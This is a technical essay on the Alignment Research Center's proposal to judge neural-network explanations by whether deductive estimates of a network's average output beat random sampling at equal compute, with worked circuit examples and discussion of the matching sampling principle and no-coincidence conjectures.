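# Judging explanations of neural networks by whether they beat sampling at equal compute

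## Sampling, estimation error and explanations

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers used in those steps, called weights, start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. Anyone with the weights can carry out the steps, but doing so does not reveal why the network behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability looks for an explanation in the network's internals, but the field has no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a recent push within the field to judge its methods by whether they have a real application.

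One such application is estimation, for example of how often a network makes a mistake. The ordinary method is to run the network on random inputs and count the mistakes. An explanation ought to provide another method, because someone who understands how the network works should be able to work out roughly how often it errs. The test is whether the estimate derived from the explanation has lower error than random sampling with the same amount of computation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, has built its research around this test since 2025 and has produced most of the existing work.

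### Loss, accuracy and frequency as averages

Training aims at a low loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output on an input is. The expected loss matters more than the loss on any single input. It is the average loss over an input distribution, which specifies how likely each possible input is. Accuracy is also an average, of a score that is 1 if the network gets an input right and 0 if it does not. So is the frequency of a given output. In experiments on small language models, Hilton and a colleague studied the event that a particular token (a word or piece of a word), such as "tree", receives the model's highest score. The probability of this event is the average of a quantity that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not.

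Let f(x) be the number that one run on the input x produces, and let μ = E[f(X)] be its average over a random input X. In each of these cases, the task is to estimate μ.

A forward pass is a single run of a network on a single input. Its compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. Some of these networks have 4 hidden layers of width 256, so they have five 256-by-256 matrices and 327,680 weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and about one addition, so a forward pass takes roughly 655,000 FLOPs and a thousand passes take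 roughly 655 million.

### The error of a random sample

Monte Carlo sampling draws N inputs independently from the distribution, runs the network on each and averages the results. Let σ² be the variance of a single run, meaning the average squared distance between f(X) and μ. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the N results has variance Nσ². Dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N², so the average has variance σ²/N, which is the mean squared error of the estimate.

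The standard measure of how good an estimator is, whether it samples or not, is its mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared difference between the estimate and the true value. It has two components:

MSE = bias² + variance

The bias is the gap between the estimator's average value and μ, and the variance is the scatter of the estimates around their own average. A sampled average has no bias, since each of the N results has mean μ. Its MSE is therefore its variance, σ²/N.

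For a quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance of one run is p(1 − p). A network that is right on 90% of inputs therefore has σ² = 0.09. With 900 random inputs, the MSE is 0.0001, and its square root, the typical size of the error, is one percentage point. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of a point takes 90,000 inputs, because the error is proportional to 1/√N. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a circuit whose output should average 0.5 according to a simple analysis but actually averages 0.49. Sampling can detect this discrepancy with about 10,000 runs, for which the formula gives a typical error of 0.005, half the gap.

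The sampling error σ²/N does not depend on the number of possible inputs, the dimension of each input, or the complexity of the network. A more complex network needs more compute per forward pass, but not more passes. Sampling also requires no understanding of the network. It is therefore hard for other methods to beat, at least when the quantity being estimated is not the probability of an event so rare that no feasible sample would contain it.

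### Deducing the average

Wu and colleagues draw an analogy between the alternative to sampling and evaluating a definite integral. One can estimate the integral of x² from 0 to 1 by drawing random points and averaging their squares. The variance of one squared draw is 4/45, so after 10,000 draws the estimate is typically off by about 0.003. Calculus gives exactly 1/3 with almost no computation. For a neural network the exact average is typically out of reach, and Wu and colleagues look for something closer to a series expansion, in which a few terms already give a good approximation.

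An approximation of this kind needs a default to use in place of facts that nobody has calculated. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) identified the main default used in mathematics. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, one estimates the average of their product, E[XY], as the product of their averages, E[X]E[Y]. Their main example is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If one treats "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability of about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs. All the known corrections together raise this estimate by only about 30%.

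The same reasoning gives the same figure for x and x + 1, but the reasoning fails completely there because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Anyone who notices this must discard the estimate. The default is therefore only as reliable as the search for connections that would make it wrong. An explanation here is a description of a network's structure that an estimation algorithm takes as input, and humans don't need to be able to read it. A good explanation includes the connections that make the default wrong.

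### A circuit with a shared input

A very small example from *Competing with sampling* is enough to carry out the whole comparison. It uses a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates acting on bits, in place of a neural network:

(x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3)

Each of the three inputs is independently 1 with probability 1/2. The output is 1 exactly when all three inputs are 1, which has probability 1/8. The clauses (x1 AND x2) and (x2 AND x3) are each 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so treating them as independent gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the probability that the output is 1.

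The naive deduction's estimate is off by 1/16, so its squared error is 1/256. The variance of one run of the circuit is 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64, so sampling with N runs has an MSE of 7/(64N), which equals 1/256 when N = 28. The naive deduction is therefore as accurate as 28 random samples. Equivalently, its variance-normalised MSE, which is its squared error divided by the variance of one run, is 1/28. The deduction takes three multiplications and a run of the circuit evaluates three gates, so the deduction achieves the accuracy of 28 runs with about the compute of one.

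This advantage holds only for small budgets. The naive deduction's error is all bias, so more compute doesn't reduce it, whereas sampling's error keeps falling. With 100 runs, sampling has an MSE of about 0.0011, against 0.0039 for the deduction. Beating sampling at larger budgets requires improving the deduction itself.

The deduction did not account for x2 occurring in both clauses. If the first clause is 1, x2 must be 1, so the second clause depends only on x3 and has probability 1/2, not 1/4. The product becomes 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which is exact. The explanation here is one short remark about the wiring, and using it takes no more compute than the naive calculation.

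Neither method is necessary for this circuit, which has only 8 possible inputs. Running all 8 gives the exact answer and takes less than a third of the compute of 28 samples. But each additional input bit doubles the number of possible inputs. At 100 bits there are about 10³⁰, and inputs that vary continuously can't be listed at all. Deduction is of interest for networks with too many possible inputs to run, where sampling is the only practical alternative.

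The figure of 28 is also specific to this circuit. Christiano and colleagues worked through another circuit with three inputs, in which two AND gates that share an input feed an exclusive-or gate (one that outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1). Treating every gate as independent gives 30/64, while the true probability is 2/8. By the same arithmetic as before, the squared error is 49/1024 and the variance of one run is 3/16, so this deduction is slightly less accurate than averaging 4 samples.

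A deduction can be worth less than one random sample. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a 2024 post from the Alignment Research Center, describes a circuit with 8 inputs that looks random but outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Someone who noticed only that the last gate is an OR would put the probability of TRUE at 3/4. A single random run gives the right answer, since the variance between runs is zero, so a deduction can match it only by being exactly right. The full explanation allows this because the bottom half of the circuit computes the negation of the top half, and a statement joined by OR to its own negation is always true.

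### Where the criterion came from

The research that led to the comparison with sampling began with a different standard of success. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues wanted to formalise heuristic reasoning, such as the argument for the twin prime conjecture, as formal logic had formalised proof. They defined a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess based on those arguments. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), calls this kind of reasoning deductive estimation and reports little earlier work that tried to formalise its rules.

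Christiano and colleagues proposed to judge such an estimator largely by its coherence. They listed six properties, including that the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, that an estimate should be consistent with any proof supplied, and that irrelevant arguments should not change it. They knew of no estimator with all six. They also wanted the estimator to accept intuitively valid arguments but not spurious ones. They contrasted deductive estimation with Monte Carlo sampling, writing that a deductive estimate can be much faster when the probability is tiny, and that analyzing structure reveals something about why the probability is what it is. None of the six properties requires the estimator to be more accurate than sampling.

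One reason to be wary of requiring accuracy is that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Take the sixth decimal digit of each of the square roots of 101 to 120 and add up the 20 digits. With no information, each digit should count as 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. The true sum is 78, so the proof makes the estimate worse even though its reasoning is sound. A fair test of accuracy therefore has to average over many cases. The paper explores such a test, but its simplest form requires only that the errors average out to zero, and an estimator can pass it while missing widely every time.

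ARC had one other yardstick before 2025, surprise accounting, which was introduced in the post about the always-TRUE circuit. It adds up, in bits, how arbitrary an explanation is and how surprising the network's behaviour remains given the explanation. For that circuit the total falls from 256 bits with no explanation to about 107 when one notices the final OR gate, and to 23 with the full explanation. The post also suggests when to stop looking, since there is no reason to expect a better explanation once the total matches the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. *Competing with sampling* therefore overstates the case a little when it says that ARC previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress", though ARC had certainly not settled on what would count as good enough.

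In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted sampling as that threshold. It reasons that researchers can check by experiment or proof whether a method meets the standard, and that the standard is tied to a use, estimating how often a network would do something catastrophic. The standard rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which holds that, given a suitable short explanation, a deductive estimate can do at least as well as sampling at any compute budget. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an outside visitor's account, also describes the organisation's work over the preceding year as organised around this principle. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, about very small networks that nobody has yet fully explained, still includes the older standard, surprise accounting, alongside MSE against compute as a way to judge an estimate of a network's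 accuracy, but calls the comparison by MSE more straightforward.

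## Stating the criterion precisely

The matching sampling principle is a claim about every network at every budget, so beating sampling on one small circuit at one budget does little to prove it. Stating a claim this general takes some notation. The version here follows the Alignment Research Center's, with slightly simplified symbols.

M is an architecture, the fixed structure of a network, and θ is the list of its parameters, or weights. M(θ, x) is the network's output, a real number, on an input x of n bits. The quantity to estimate is E_x[M(θ, x)], the average output when x is uniformly random. π is the explanation, and |π| and |θ| are the lengths of π and θ. The tolerance ε is a positive number that sets both the accuracy required and the time allowed. G is the estimator, an algorithm that takes θ, π and ε and returns a number. O(...) means "at most a constant multiple of".

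### The first version

ARC's first version states that every architecture M has an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π with |π| ≤ O(|θ|) for which three things hold at every ε:

1. G runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), where Time(M) is the time of one forward pass.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M(θ, x)])² ≤ ε² · Var_x[M(θ, x)].
3. G is mechanistic, which means roughly that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure and does not generalise from sampled runs.

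The limits on the estimator's time and error equal the time and error of averaging 1/ε² random samples. With N = 1/ε², the squared sampling error σ²/N becomes ε² times the variance, and the N forward passes take Time(M)/ε². If ε = 0.01, for instance, the estimator may take as long as 10,000 forward passes, and its squared error may be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance of one run. For the networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers that Wu and colleagues studied, 10,000 forward passes take about 6.6 billion FLOPs.

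The order of the clauses matters. G comes before θ, so the estimator can't be tailored to one particular network, and anything specific to the network has to go into π. The explanation π comes before ε, so the same π must work for a budget of ten samples and one of ten billion. The constant hidden in O(...) weakens the claim, though. An estimator that took fifty times as long as sampling at every ε would satisfy the time limit but still be less accurate than sampling at equal compute. A proof that a method meets the principle therefore doesn't show that it beats sampling in practice.

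### A random context

The first version is too easy to satisfy, because π can be the answer itself. If M outputs only 0 or 1, its average over n-bit inputs is a whole number divided by 2ⁿ, so n + 1 bits are enough to write it exactly. A network normally has far more parameters than input bits, so the answer fits easily within the length limit and G only has to copy it. Copying takes almost no time and gives no error, whatever ε is. Ruling out such a G as not mechanistic would make the criterion depend on a word that ARC has not formally defined.

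ARC's repair starts from the thought that someone who understands a network can answer many questions about it, and not only the one they prepared for. The network now has two inputs, and its output is M(θ, c, x). The context c is a string of random bits that fixes the question, and the average to estimate runs over x alone. If the whole input were a prompt, for example, c might be its first half, and the question would be how the network behaves on average over all possible second halves. The explanation may depend on θ but not on c. The error condition becomes

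E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(θ, c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M(θ, c, x)]]

and the rest stays as it was. This is the statement that ARC is willing to stand behind. It asserts only that a suitable π exists. A separate train-and-explain version also requires an algorithm that finds π with compute proportional to that of training.

An explanation that just listed answers would now need one for every context. With 100 bits of context there are about 10³⁰ contexts, far more than any network has parameters. With 20 bits there are only about a million, and for a network with a billion parameters the whole table would fit. The device therefore works only when the contexts greatly outnumber the parameters, which is worth checking when applying the criterion to an actual network.

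Both sides of the inequality are averages over c. A bound that held for each c separately would be a stronger guarantee, but ARC considers it too much to require. For example, if c is the text of a computer program and M runs that program on x, the estimator would have to be accurate for every program, however difficult, using a π that cannot depend on the program.

Because the condition averages error over contexts, an estimator can satisfy it and still be badly wrong in rare cases. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1 and its variance averages 0.1 across contexts. An estimator that is exact except on one context in a million, where it is off by 1, has an average squared error of one in a million. That satisfies the condition at any budget up to 100,000 samples. So the principle implies good estimates on typical contexts, but not on a context that somebody picked because the estimator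 gets it wrong.

The tolerance ε is almost unnecessary. For any M, let M′ be the architecture that runs M on m independent inputs and averages the m outputs. M′ has the same average as M, takes m times as long and has 1/m of the variance, so matching one sample of M′ is the same as matching m samples of M. Requiring G only to match a single random run, for every architecture, would therefore nearly imply the full principle. The implication is incomplete because the same estimator would have to work for every m.

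### Why the claim is only to match

The principle requires G only to match sampling, even though knowing a network's structure should give it an advantage. ARC explains why with an example. Take a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first 10 affect the output. These 10 bits have 1,024 possible settings, and the outputs on them follow no pattern, but 49% of them happen to be 1. A good explanation of this circuit includes the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but not the 49% figure, which is an accident, so G has to find that figure by running the circuit. With time for 1,024 runs, G gets the exact average, while sampling with the same number of runs is typically off by 1.6 percentage points.

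Now suppose there is time for only 512 runs. G runs half of the settings and counts each of the others as 1/2. If the outputs are like fair coin flips, each of the 512 settings that G didn't run adds an independent error with variance 1/4 to a sum that G divides by 1,024. The expected squared error is 512 × 1/4 ÷ 1,024², or 1/8,192. For sampling with 512 runs, it is 1/4 ÷ 512, or 1/2,048. The explanation reduces the expected squared error by a factor of four, which ARC describes as not dramatic.

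More generally, if G has time to run a fraction f of the settings, its squared error is f(1 − f) times that of sampling. This ratio peaks at 1/4 when f = 1/2, so 512 runs is the budget at which this explanation helps least. With 51 runs, G's squared error is about a twentieth of sampling's, mainly because 1/2 is already a good guess. ARC expects many networks to have a range of unhelpful budgets, which allow time to compute a substantial fraction of the unpredictable values but not all of them. A principle that must hold for every θ and every ε can't guarantee a large gain at those budgets.

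ARC expects much more than a tie with sampling on trained networks. It gives the example of a detector of catastrophic behaviour that outputs 1 only if three separate conditions hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the detector's average output is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the detector directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but one could roughly estimate the three probabilities with about 3 million runs in total and multiply them. Trained networks presumably contain a lot of structure, most of it far more intricate than this. ARC reasons that an estimator that can match sampling on every network will beat it by a wide margin on the structured ones, at least when ε is not tiny.

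ARC states that last step only as a hope. The principle does not imply it, since an estimator that exactly matched sampling in every case would satisfy all the principle's conditions without ever improving on sampling. The detector example also assumes we know that its three conditions are independent, which would be the hard part to establish in a real network.

### The argument for the principle

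ARC has no proof of the principle. It has an intuitive argument, which begins with the circuit that averages 0.49 and not the expected 0.5. Laid out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. If the average output differs from the naive deduction by more than chance allows, something in the network's structure is responsible.
2. That structure has a description of length O(|θ|).
3. With this description, an estimator can correct the deduction in no more time than sampling needs.

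If all three are true, an estimator can handle any discrepancy that sampling could detect. It can use the discrepancy's explanation if there is one, and if the discrepancy is due to chance, it can run as many cases as time allows, as with the 1,024 settings.

Whether a discrepancy is large enough to suggest a structural cause depends on how many independent values lie behind the average. If the outputs of a 100-bit circuit were 2¹⁰⁰ separate coin flips, their average would typically miss 0.5 by about 2⁻⁵¹, and a gap of 0.01 would be about 20 trillion times that. If only 10 of the bits matter, there are 1,024 flips, whose average typically misses by 0.016, so an average of 0.49 would be unremarkable. Hilton makes a similar point about the number of coincidences to expect. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of coming true, around ten of them will.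 Only a number clearly above ten would need an explanation.

The premise is related to mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* recounts his argument about the decimal digits of pi. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of them, but mathematicians believe it because they see no sign of a reason for any digit to be more or less common. Some suspicious patterns are real, such as the fact that, in a certain sense, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are more common than primes that leave 1. Mathematicians understand informally why this happens, though the only proof assumes strong forms of the unproved Riemann hypothesis.

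Cases like these are suggestive, but an informal principle is hard to refute, so ARC proposed a conjecture that could be refuted. It concerns reversible circuits, in which each gate's output determines its input, that map 3n bits to 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving such an output, so a random circuit should have around 2ⁿ inputs that do. The chance of having none is about e to the power −2ⁿ, which for n = 10 is e⁻¹⁰²⁴. Some circuits still have none. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has none because it turns the final zeros into ones.

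ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking algorithm with two properties. For every circuit with the coincidence, some advice of length polynomial in the circuit's size makes the algorithm accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept. An earlier attempt used circuits that always output 1. One defect was that an algorithm could have both properties without using advice, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. That seems not to work for the present version, because for large n the hits are too rare for sampling to find.

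The conjecture is open, and there are reasons to doubt it. With 100% in place of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists believe this is false. ARC regards its own claim as much weaker, but the similarity is still a reason for concern. The notes *refuting NCP* take the view that no-coincidence principles should hold for roughly compressible systems but not in general. ARC has said that a refutation might lead it to stop believing that neural networks are explainable in the relevant sense. A proof would be of limited help, because the advice in the conjecture need not describe any structure, as ARC concedes, and because accepting or rejecting a circuit is easier than estimating an average to within a given error.

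A discrepancy can also come from the search for θ rather than from the network's structure. Suppose each θ gives what is effectively a new random function, and someone tries one θ after another until the average output is unusually high. ARC allows π to include the claim that θ is an unlucky choice, even though G cannot verify it. Without this allowance, G would need more time. The most extreme of 2^|θ| random functions lies about √|θ| standard deviations from the mean, so the squared error of an estimator that doesn't account for the search is larger by a factor of about |θ|. ARC's alternative version, which requires verifiable explanations, raises the time limit by exactly this factor, which is infeasible for a large network. Allowing unverified claims keeps the principle viable but somewhat weakens the meaning of "explanation", since merely asserting that an average is unusually high is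 close to stating the answer.

**Does the cause have a short description?** ARC wants π to be short partly because it hopes to learn π alongside θ, and a much longer π would slow this down. It also argues that an object with much more non-redundant structure than its own size would itself be an outrageous coincidence. But this argument relies on the no-coincidence principle, so someone who doubts that principle has no independent reason to accept the limit on length.

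The limit on length need not exclude any information, because the parameters determine everything about the network and are themselves a description of length |θ|. The difficulty is the time needed to use a description. In a personal account of the agenda, a researcher at ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a set of training data. A short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with the random seed, determines the network completely, but using this description would mean running the training again. A longer description might be faster to use, and the researcher speculates that an explanation could be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. The premise requires a description that is both short enough and fast enough, and nobody has shown that one always exists. Even the no-coincidence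 conjecture requires only polynomial length, although ARC thinks nearly linear length would be enough.

ARC mainly supports the premise that an estimator can use a full explanation by claiming that if G still does worse than sampling after reading π, then π can't have been a full explanation. This comes close to making the premise true by definition, because every failure counts against the explanation rather than the principle. A refutation would require proving that no short π works for some network, and it is hard to see how one would do that.

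There is little evidence in favour, too. The researcher at ARC grants that the organisation has no good way to encode structure and does not completely understand what to do with structure once it is found. ARC also does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. The researcher says that good toy examples would be a large step forward, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

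ARC has proposed one way an estimator might use an explanation. Say that θ is compressible if a much shorter program can quickly rebuild it. The first task is to find an estimator that works without an explanation on every θ that is not compressible. For a compressible θ, the explanation π would be the shorter program, and the estimator would work on π instead of θ. The proposal assumes that any structure that could lead to a wrong deduction also makes a shorter description possible. If so, methods for random networks would carry over to structured ones. ARC hopes this will work, but is unsure whether a process running alongside training could find the compression in time.

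Cryptography provides a further objection, but to the related claim that π can be worked out from the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the scrambled version reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, nobody could efficiently work out π from them. This wouldn't refute the principle, which requires only that π exist, and the original program might well serve as π. It does show that knowing an explanation exists is of little use if nobody can find it.

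### Turing machines

The principle's breadth is clearest when M is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The parameters θ are then the program, c and x are its input, and a cut-off after a million steps ensures that it halts. The principle then implies that a single estimator can match sampling on every such program, given an explanation whose length is at most a constant multiple of the program's. The program need not be a neural network; it could test numbers for primality or simulate a physical system.

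A solution to this case would also solve all the others, because any network M with parameters θ is equivalent to a program of length |θ| plus a constant that depends only on M. To estimate the network's average, one would give this program to the universal estimator.

In a variant without explanations, θ is empty and the random context c is the program, so G has to match sampling on average over random programs. Most of these do nothing interesting, but G cannot ignore the few with intricate structure. Each program of a given length has a fixed share in the average, so the error on every one of them must go to zero as ε shrinks. With enough time, G could achieve this by running each program on all its inputs, but it is difficult to match sampling at every ε along the way. ARC calls this variant "arguably bold" and supposes that G would have to search systematically for structure, because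 it would have to find the explanations itself.

Wu and colleagues state an even broader version of the conjecture, in which a mechanistic procedure can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the training history or selection process behind any parameters. If this is true, one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies. Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold, and their intuition is that blindly checking things should never be better than choosing deliberately what to check. But deliberation also takes compute, and this intuition doesn't explain why it would always fit within the compute budget.

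### Problems solved without an explanation

In the cases ARC has solved, θ is empty and everything that varies is in the random context c. There is no π, because a random instance has no special structure to describe. Wide random MLPs are among these cases, with the network's weights as c. The ARC researcher's account states the principle only for average performance over random instances of an architecture.

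The first problem ARC tackled was the intersection of random half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which here passes through the origin. Each of k random vectors in n dimensions defines one boundary, and the task is to estimate the probability that a random direction x lies on the positive side of all k. This is also the probability that all k neurons of a one-layer network with random weights are active. M(c, x) is a product of k factors, one per boundary, each equal to 1 if x is on the positive side and 0 if not.

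The estimator multiplies the factors in one at a time. The product would soon become too complicated to store, so after each multiplication the estimator replaces it with the closest polynomial of degree d, where d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². In 100 dimensions, a budget of 10,000 samples allows degree 2 and a budget of a million allows degree 3. At the end, the estimator computes the average of the last polynomial exactly. Finding the closest polynomial by ordinary regression would take time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow to beat sampling. ARC reduced this to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, by writing the polynomials as combinations of Hermite polynomials.

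ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other averages of products. The simplification after each step should preserve whatever matters most for the remaining factors. Those factors are random, but their distribution is known, so the estimator can use linear algebra to choose which components of the current product to keep. The largest component left out determines the worst possible error. This works when the problem has enough symmetry to make the calculation fast.

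One such problem is to estimate what fraction of all true-or-false assignments satisfy every clause of a random 3-CNF formula. Each clause requires at least one of three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A random assignment satisfies a single clause with probability 7/8, so treating the clauses as independent gives the same estimate, (7/8)ᵏ, for every formula with k clauses. A better estimate must account for which clauses share variables. ARC reports that its estimators for formulas and for half-spaces roughly match or outperform sampling, up to logarithmic factors. A second method for formulas also handles some problems that are not purely random. It allows certain coefficients that describe each factor to have any size, as long as their signs are random.

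The permanent of a matrix is, up to scaling, another average of products. Each product multiplies one entry from each row, with no two from the same column, and the permanent is the sum over all such choices. In its 2025 post, ARC listed permanents of random matrices with entries of −1 and 1 among the problems it had solved, but in the later post it calls this case trivial because the products are pairwise uncorrelated. For an n-by-n matrix, always guessing that the average product is zero gives an expected squared error of only 1/n!. For n = 20, that is less than the error from sampling a billion billion products. Matrices of 0s and 1s are a real test, and ARC says it is further behind on those. It has released the details of all these methods as working notes, not as a finished paper.

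None of these problems has parameters or an explanation, so the results support only the part of the argument about chance, which is that deduction can often do as well as sampling where there is no special structure. They are not evidence that structure always has a short description, or that an estimator could use one. The methods also rely heavily on symmetry. ARC has a solution only for special cases when the vectors that define the half-spaces come from a normal distribution that is wider in some directions than in others. It has no solution for half-spaces that a learning algorithm has adjusted to reduce a loss, and it doesn't know whether an estimator would need an explanation there.

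## Deciding whether an estimate counts as an explanation

The matching sampling principle would be trivially true if it didn't require the estimator to be mechanistic, because averaging random runs already meets its limits on time and error. For a network trained to have a low loss, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also takes an explanation to be a mechanistic estimate of that loss. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", and says only that its opinions about what counts are strong enough to guide its research.

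Loosely, a mechanistic estimate finds the reason an average is what it is, while sampling only lets us infer that some reason exists. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a thesis written mostly at ARC, Gabriel Wu (2025) describes the difference as one of direction. The definition of a circuit determines its general properties, and these determine its output on each input. Deduction follows that order, while induction starts from the outputs on a few inputs, works back to a property that would explain them, and uses it to predict the other outputs.

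The direction of a deduction matters because deduction alone isn't enough for explanation. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an outside explainer, compares ARC's idea to the deductive-nomological model in philosophy, in which an explanation consists of general laws and starting conditions that logically entail the event. A well-known problem with that model is that one can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Requiring deductions to run from the definition to its consequences would exclude such cases, though Wu states this requirement only informally.

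Wu also describes deduction-projection estimators, a family of methods that ARC accepts as mechanistic but doesn't offer as a definition of the term. These methods calculate exactly until an intermediate result becomes too complicated to store, then replace it with the closest member of a simpler family and continue. Without these replacements, the final answer would be exact. The half-space algorithm has this form, since it keeps replacing a product with the closest polynomial. It needs no separate explanation π, because the choice of simpler family already contains the insight.

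### A hundred inputs that all give 1

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates the requirement with a network that takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1. A crude argument suggests that the average output is 0 and reveals nothing else about the network's structure. The estimator then runs the network on 100 different inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ for n = 100, because 100 outputs are known to be 1 and nothing justifies changing the estimate of 0 for the other 2ⁿ − 100 inputs.

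In Gabriel Wu's version, the initial guess is 1/2. The estimate becomes (½(2ⁿ − 100) + 100)/2ⁿ, or 1/2 + 50/2ⁿ, so for large n the hundred runs again change almost nothing. Similarly, in the sum of square-root digits, proving that the first digit is 5 left the estimates for the other 19 at 4.5 each.

This is absurd as a belief about the network. If the outputs were fair coin flips, 100 ones in a row would have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Someone who expected coin flips, but allowed a one-in-a-billion chance that the network always outputs 1, should now favour the always-1 hypothesis by about 10²¹ to 1. If that hypothesis is true, the mechanistic estimate is wrong by almost the largest possible amount, while a single random run gives the exact answer. Wu accepts that inductive arguments are often more convincing than deductive ones, and that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would use both.

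The figure makes sense only as a measure of how much the explanation accounts for. Christiano and colleagues intend the estimator's output to be only as sophisticated as the arguments supplied to it. ARC believes that a network that always outputs 1 has a short explanation for doing so, and the estimator's error is huge because nobody has supplied that explanation. If the estimator could return 1 from the runs alone, we could not use its accuracy to judge the explanation. The verdict is therefore sensible in a test of explanations, but it would be foolish to rely on it when deciding whether to use the network, because the hundred runs are excellent evidence for that decision.

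An estimate can also count as an explanation if it relies on running the network. Suppose n = 100 and the explanation establishes that only the first 10 bits affect the output. If no two of the 100 inputs share the same first 10 bits, each run determines the output for 2⁹⁰ inputs, and the estimate rises to 100/1,024, or about 0.098. If the explanation establishes that no bit affects the output, one run is enough to justify an estimate of 1. The runs are the same in every case, but the estimate rises because the known structure lets each run determine the output for more inputs.

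### Borderline methods

ARC suggests a rule of thumb, which it admits is not entirely correct, that an estimator is deductive if it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. The rule has to mention pseudorandom sampling because, as Wu points out, one can make a sampling algorithm deterministic by replacing its coin flips with the output of a pseudorandom generator and averaging over all the generator's seeds. The resulting algorithm still generalises from the inputs it ran. But the rule excludes ARC's own example of the catastrophe detector with three independent conditions, where sampling estimates the three probabilities and only the decision to multiply them comes from the detector's structure.

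Quadrature, which estimates a function's average from its values at fixed points, satisfies the rule. Simpson's rule, for example, gives the two ends of an interval a weight of 1/6 each and the midpoint a weight of 4/6. For x² between 0 and 1, it gives an average of (0 + 4 × 1/4 + 1)/6 = 1/3, which is exact. Simpson's rule is exact for every polynomial of degree 3 or less, so the result is a deduction if we know the function is such a polynomial, but if we know nothing about the function, the same three values are only a small, evenly spaced sample.

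Whether well-placed points count as insight into the network therefore depends on the label. On random MLPs of width 256, Wu and colleagues tried scrambled Sobol points, which cover the input space more evenly than random ones, and found a gain of 1 to 10 times over plain sampling. The scrambling is random, but an unscrambled sequence would pass ARC's rule, even though the same points could be used for any network and contain no information about this one.

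The rule can also be too strict. Covariance propagation, a deduction-projection estimator, models the activations of each layer as a Gaussian distribution. To carry the covariance of two neurons through the nonlinear function, it has to compute a two-variable integral that has no closed form, and a numerical method for this may use random points. Gabriel Wu argues that this is acceptable because a two-variable problem is small enough to explore thoroughly. He prefers the numerical method to a purely analytic alternative that would probably be less accurate.

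A control variate combines deduction and sampling. It is a simpler function g that roughly follows the network's output f and whose average can be calculated. One samples the difference f − g and adds the calculated average of g to the result. For example, the naive deduction for the circuit (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3) assumed that the second clause has probability 1/4 regardless of the first, so let g be 1/4 when the first clause is 1 and 0 otherwise. The average of g is 1/16, half the true answer. The difference f − g is 3/4 with probability 1/8, −1/4 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1/16 and its variance is 19/256. The variance of f is 28/256, so 19 runs with g are as accurate as 28 without it, and the estimate no longer has the bias of the naive deduction.

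ARC's rule excludes this method because it uses random runs, although the reduction in variance comes entirely from analyzing the wiring. That reduction directly shows whether the analysis is useful, and excluding the method would only hide this. But the exclusion is right if the goal is to explain why the average is 1/8, since sampling supplies half the answer without giving a reason.

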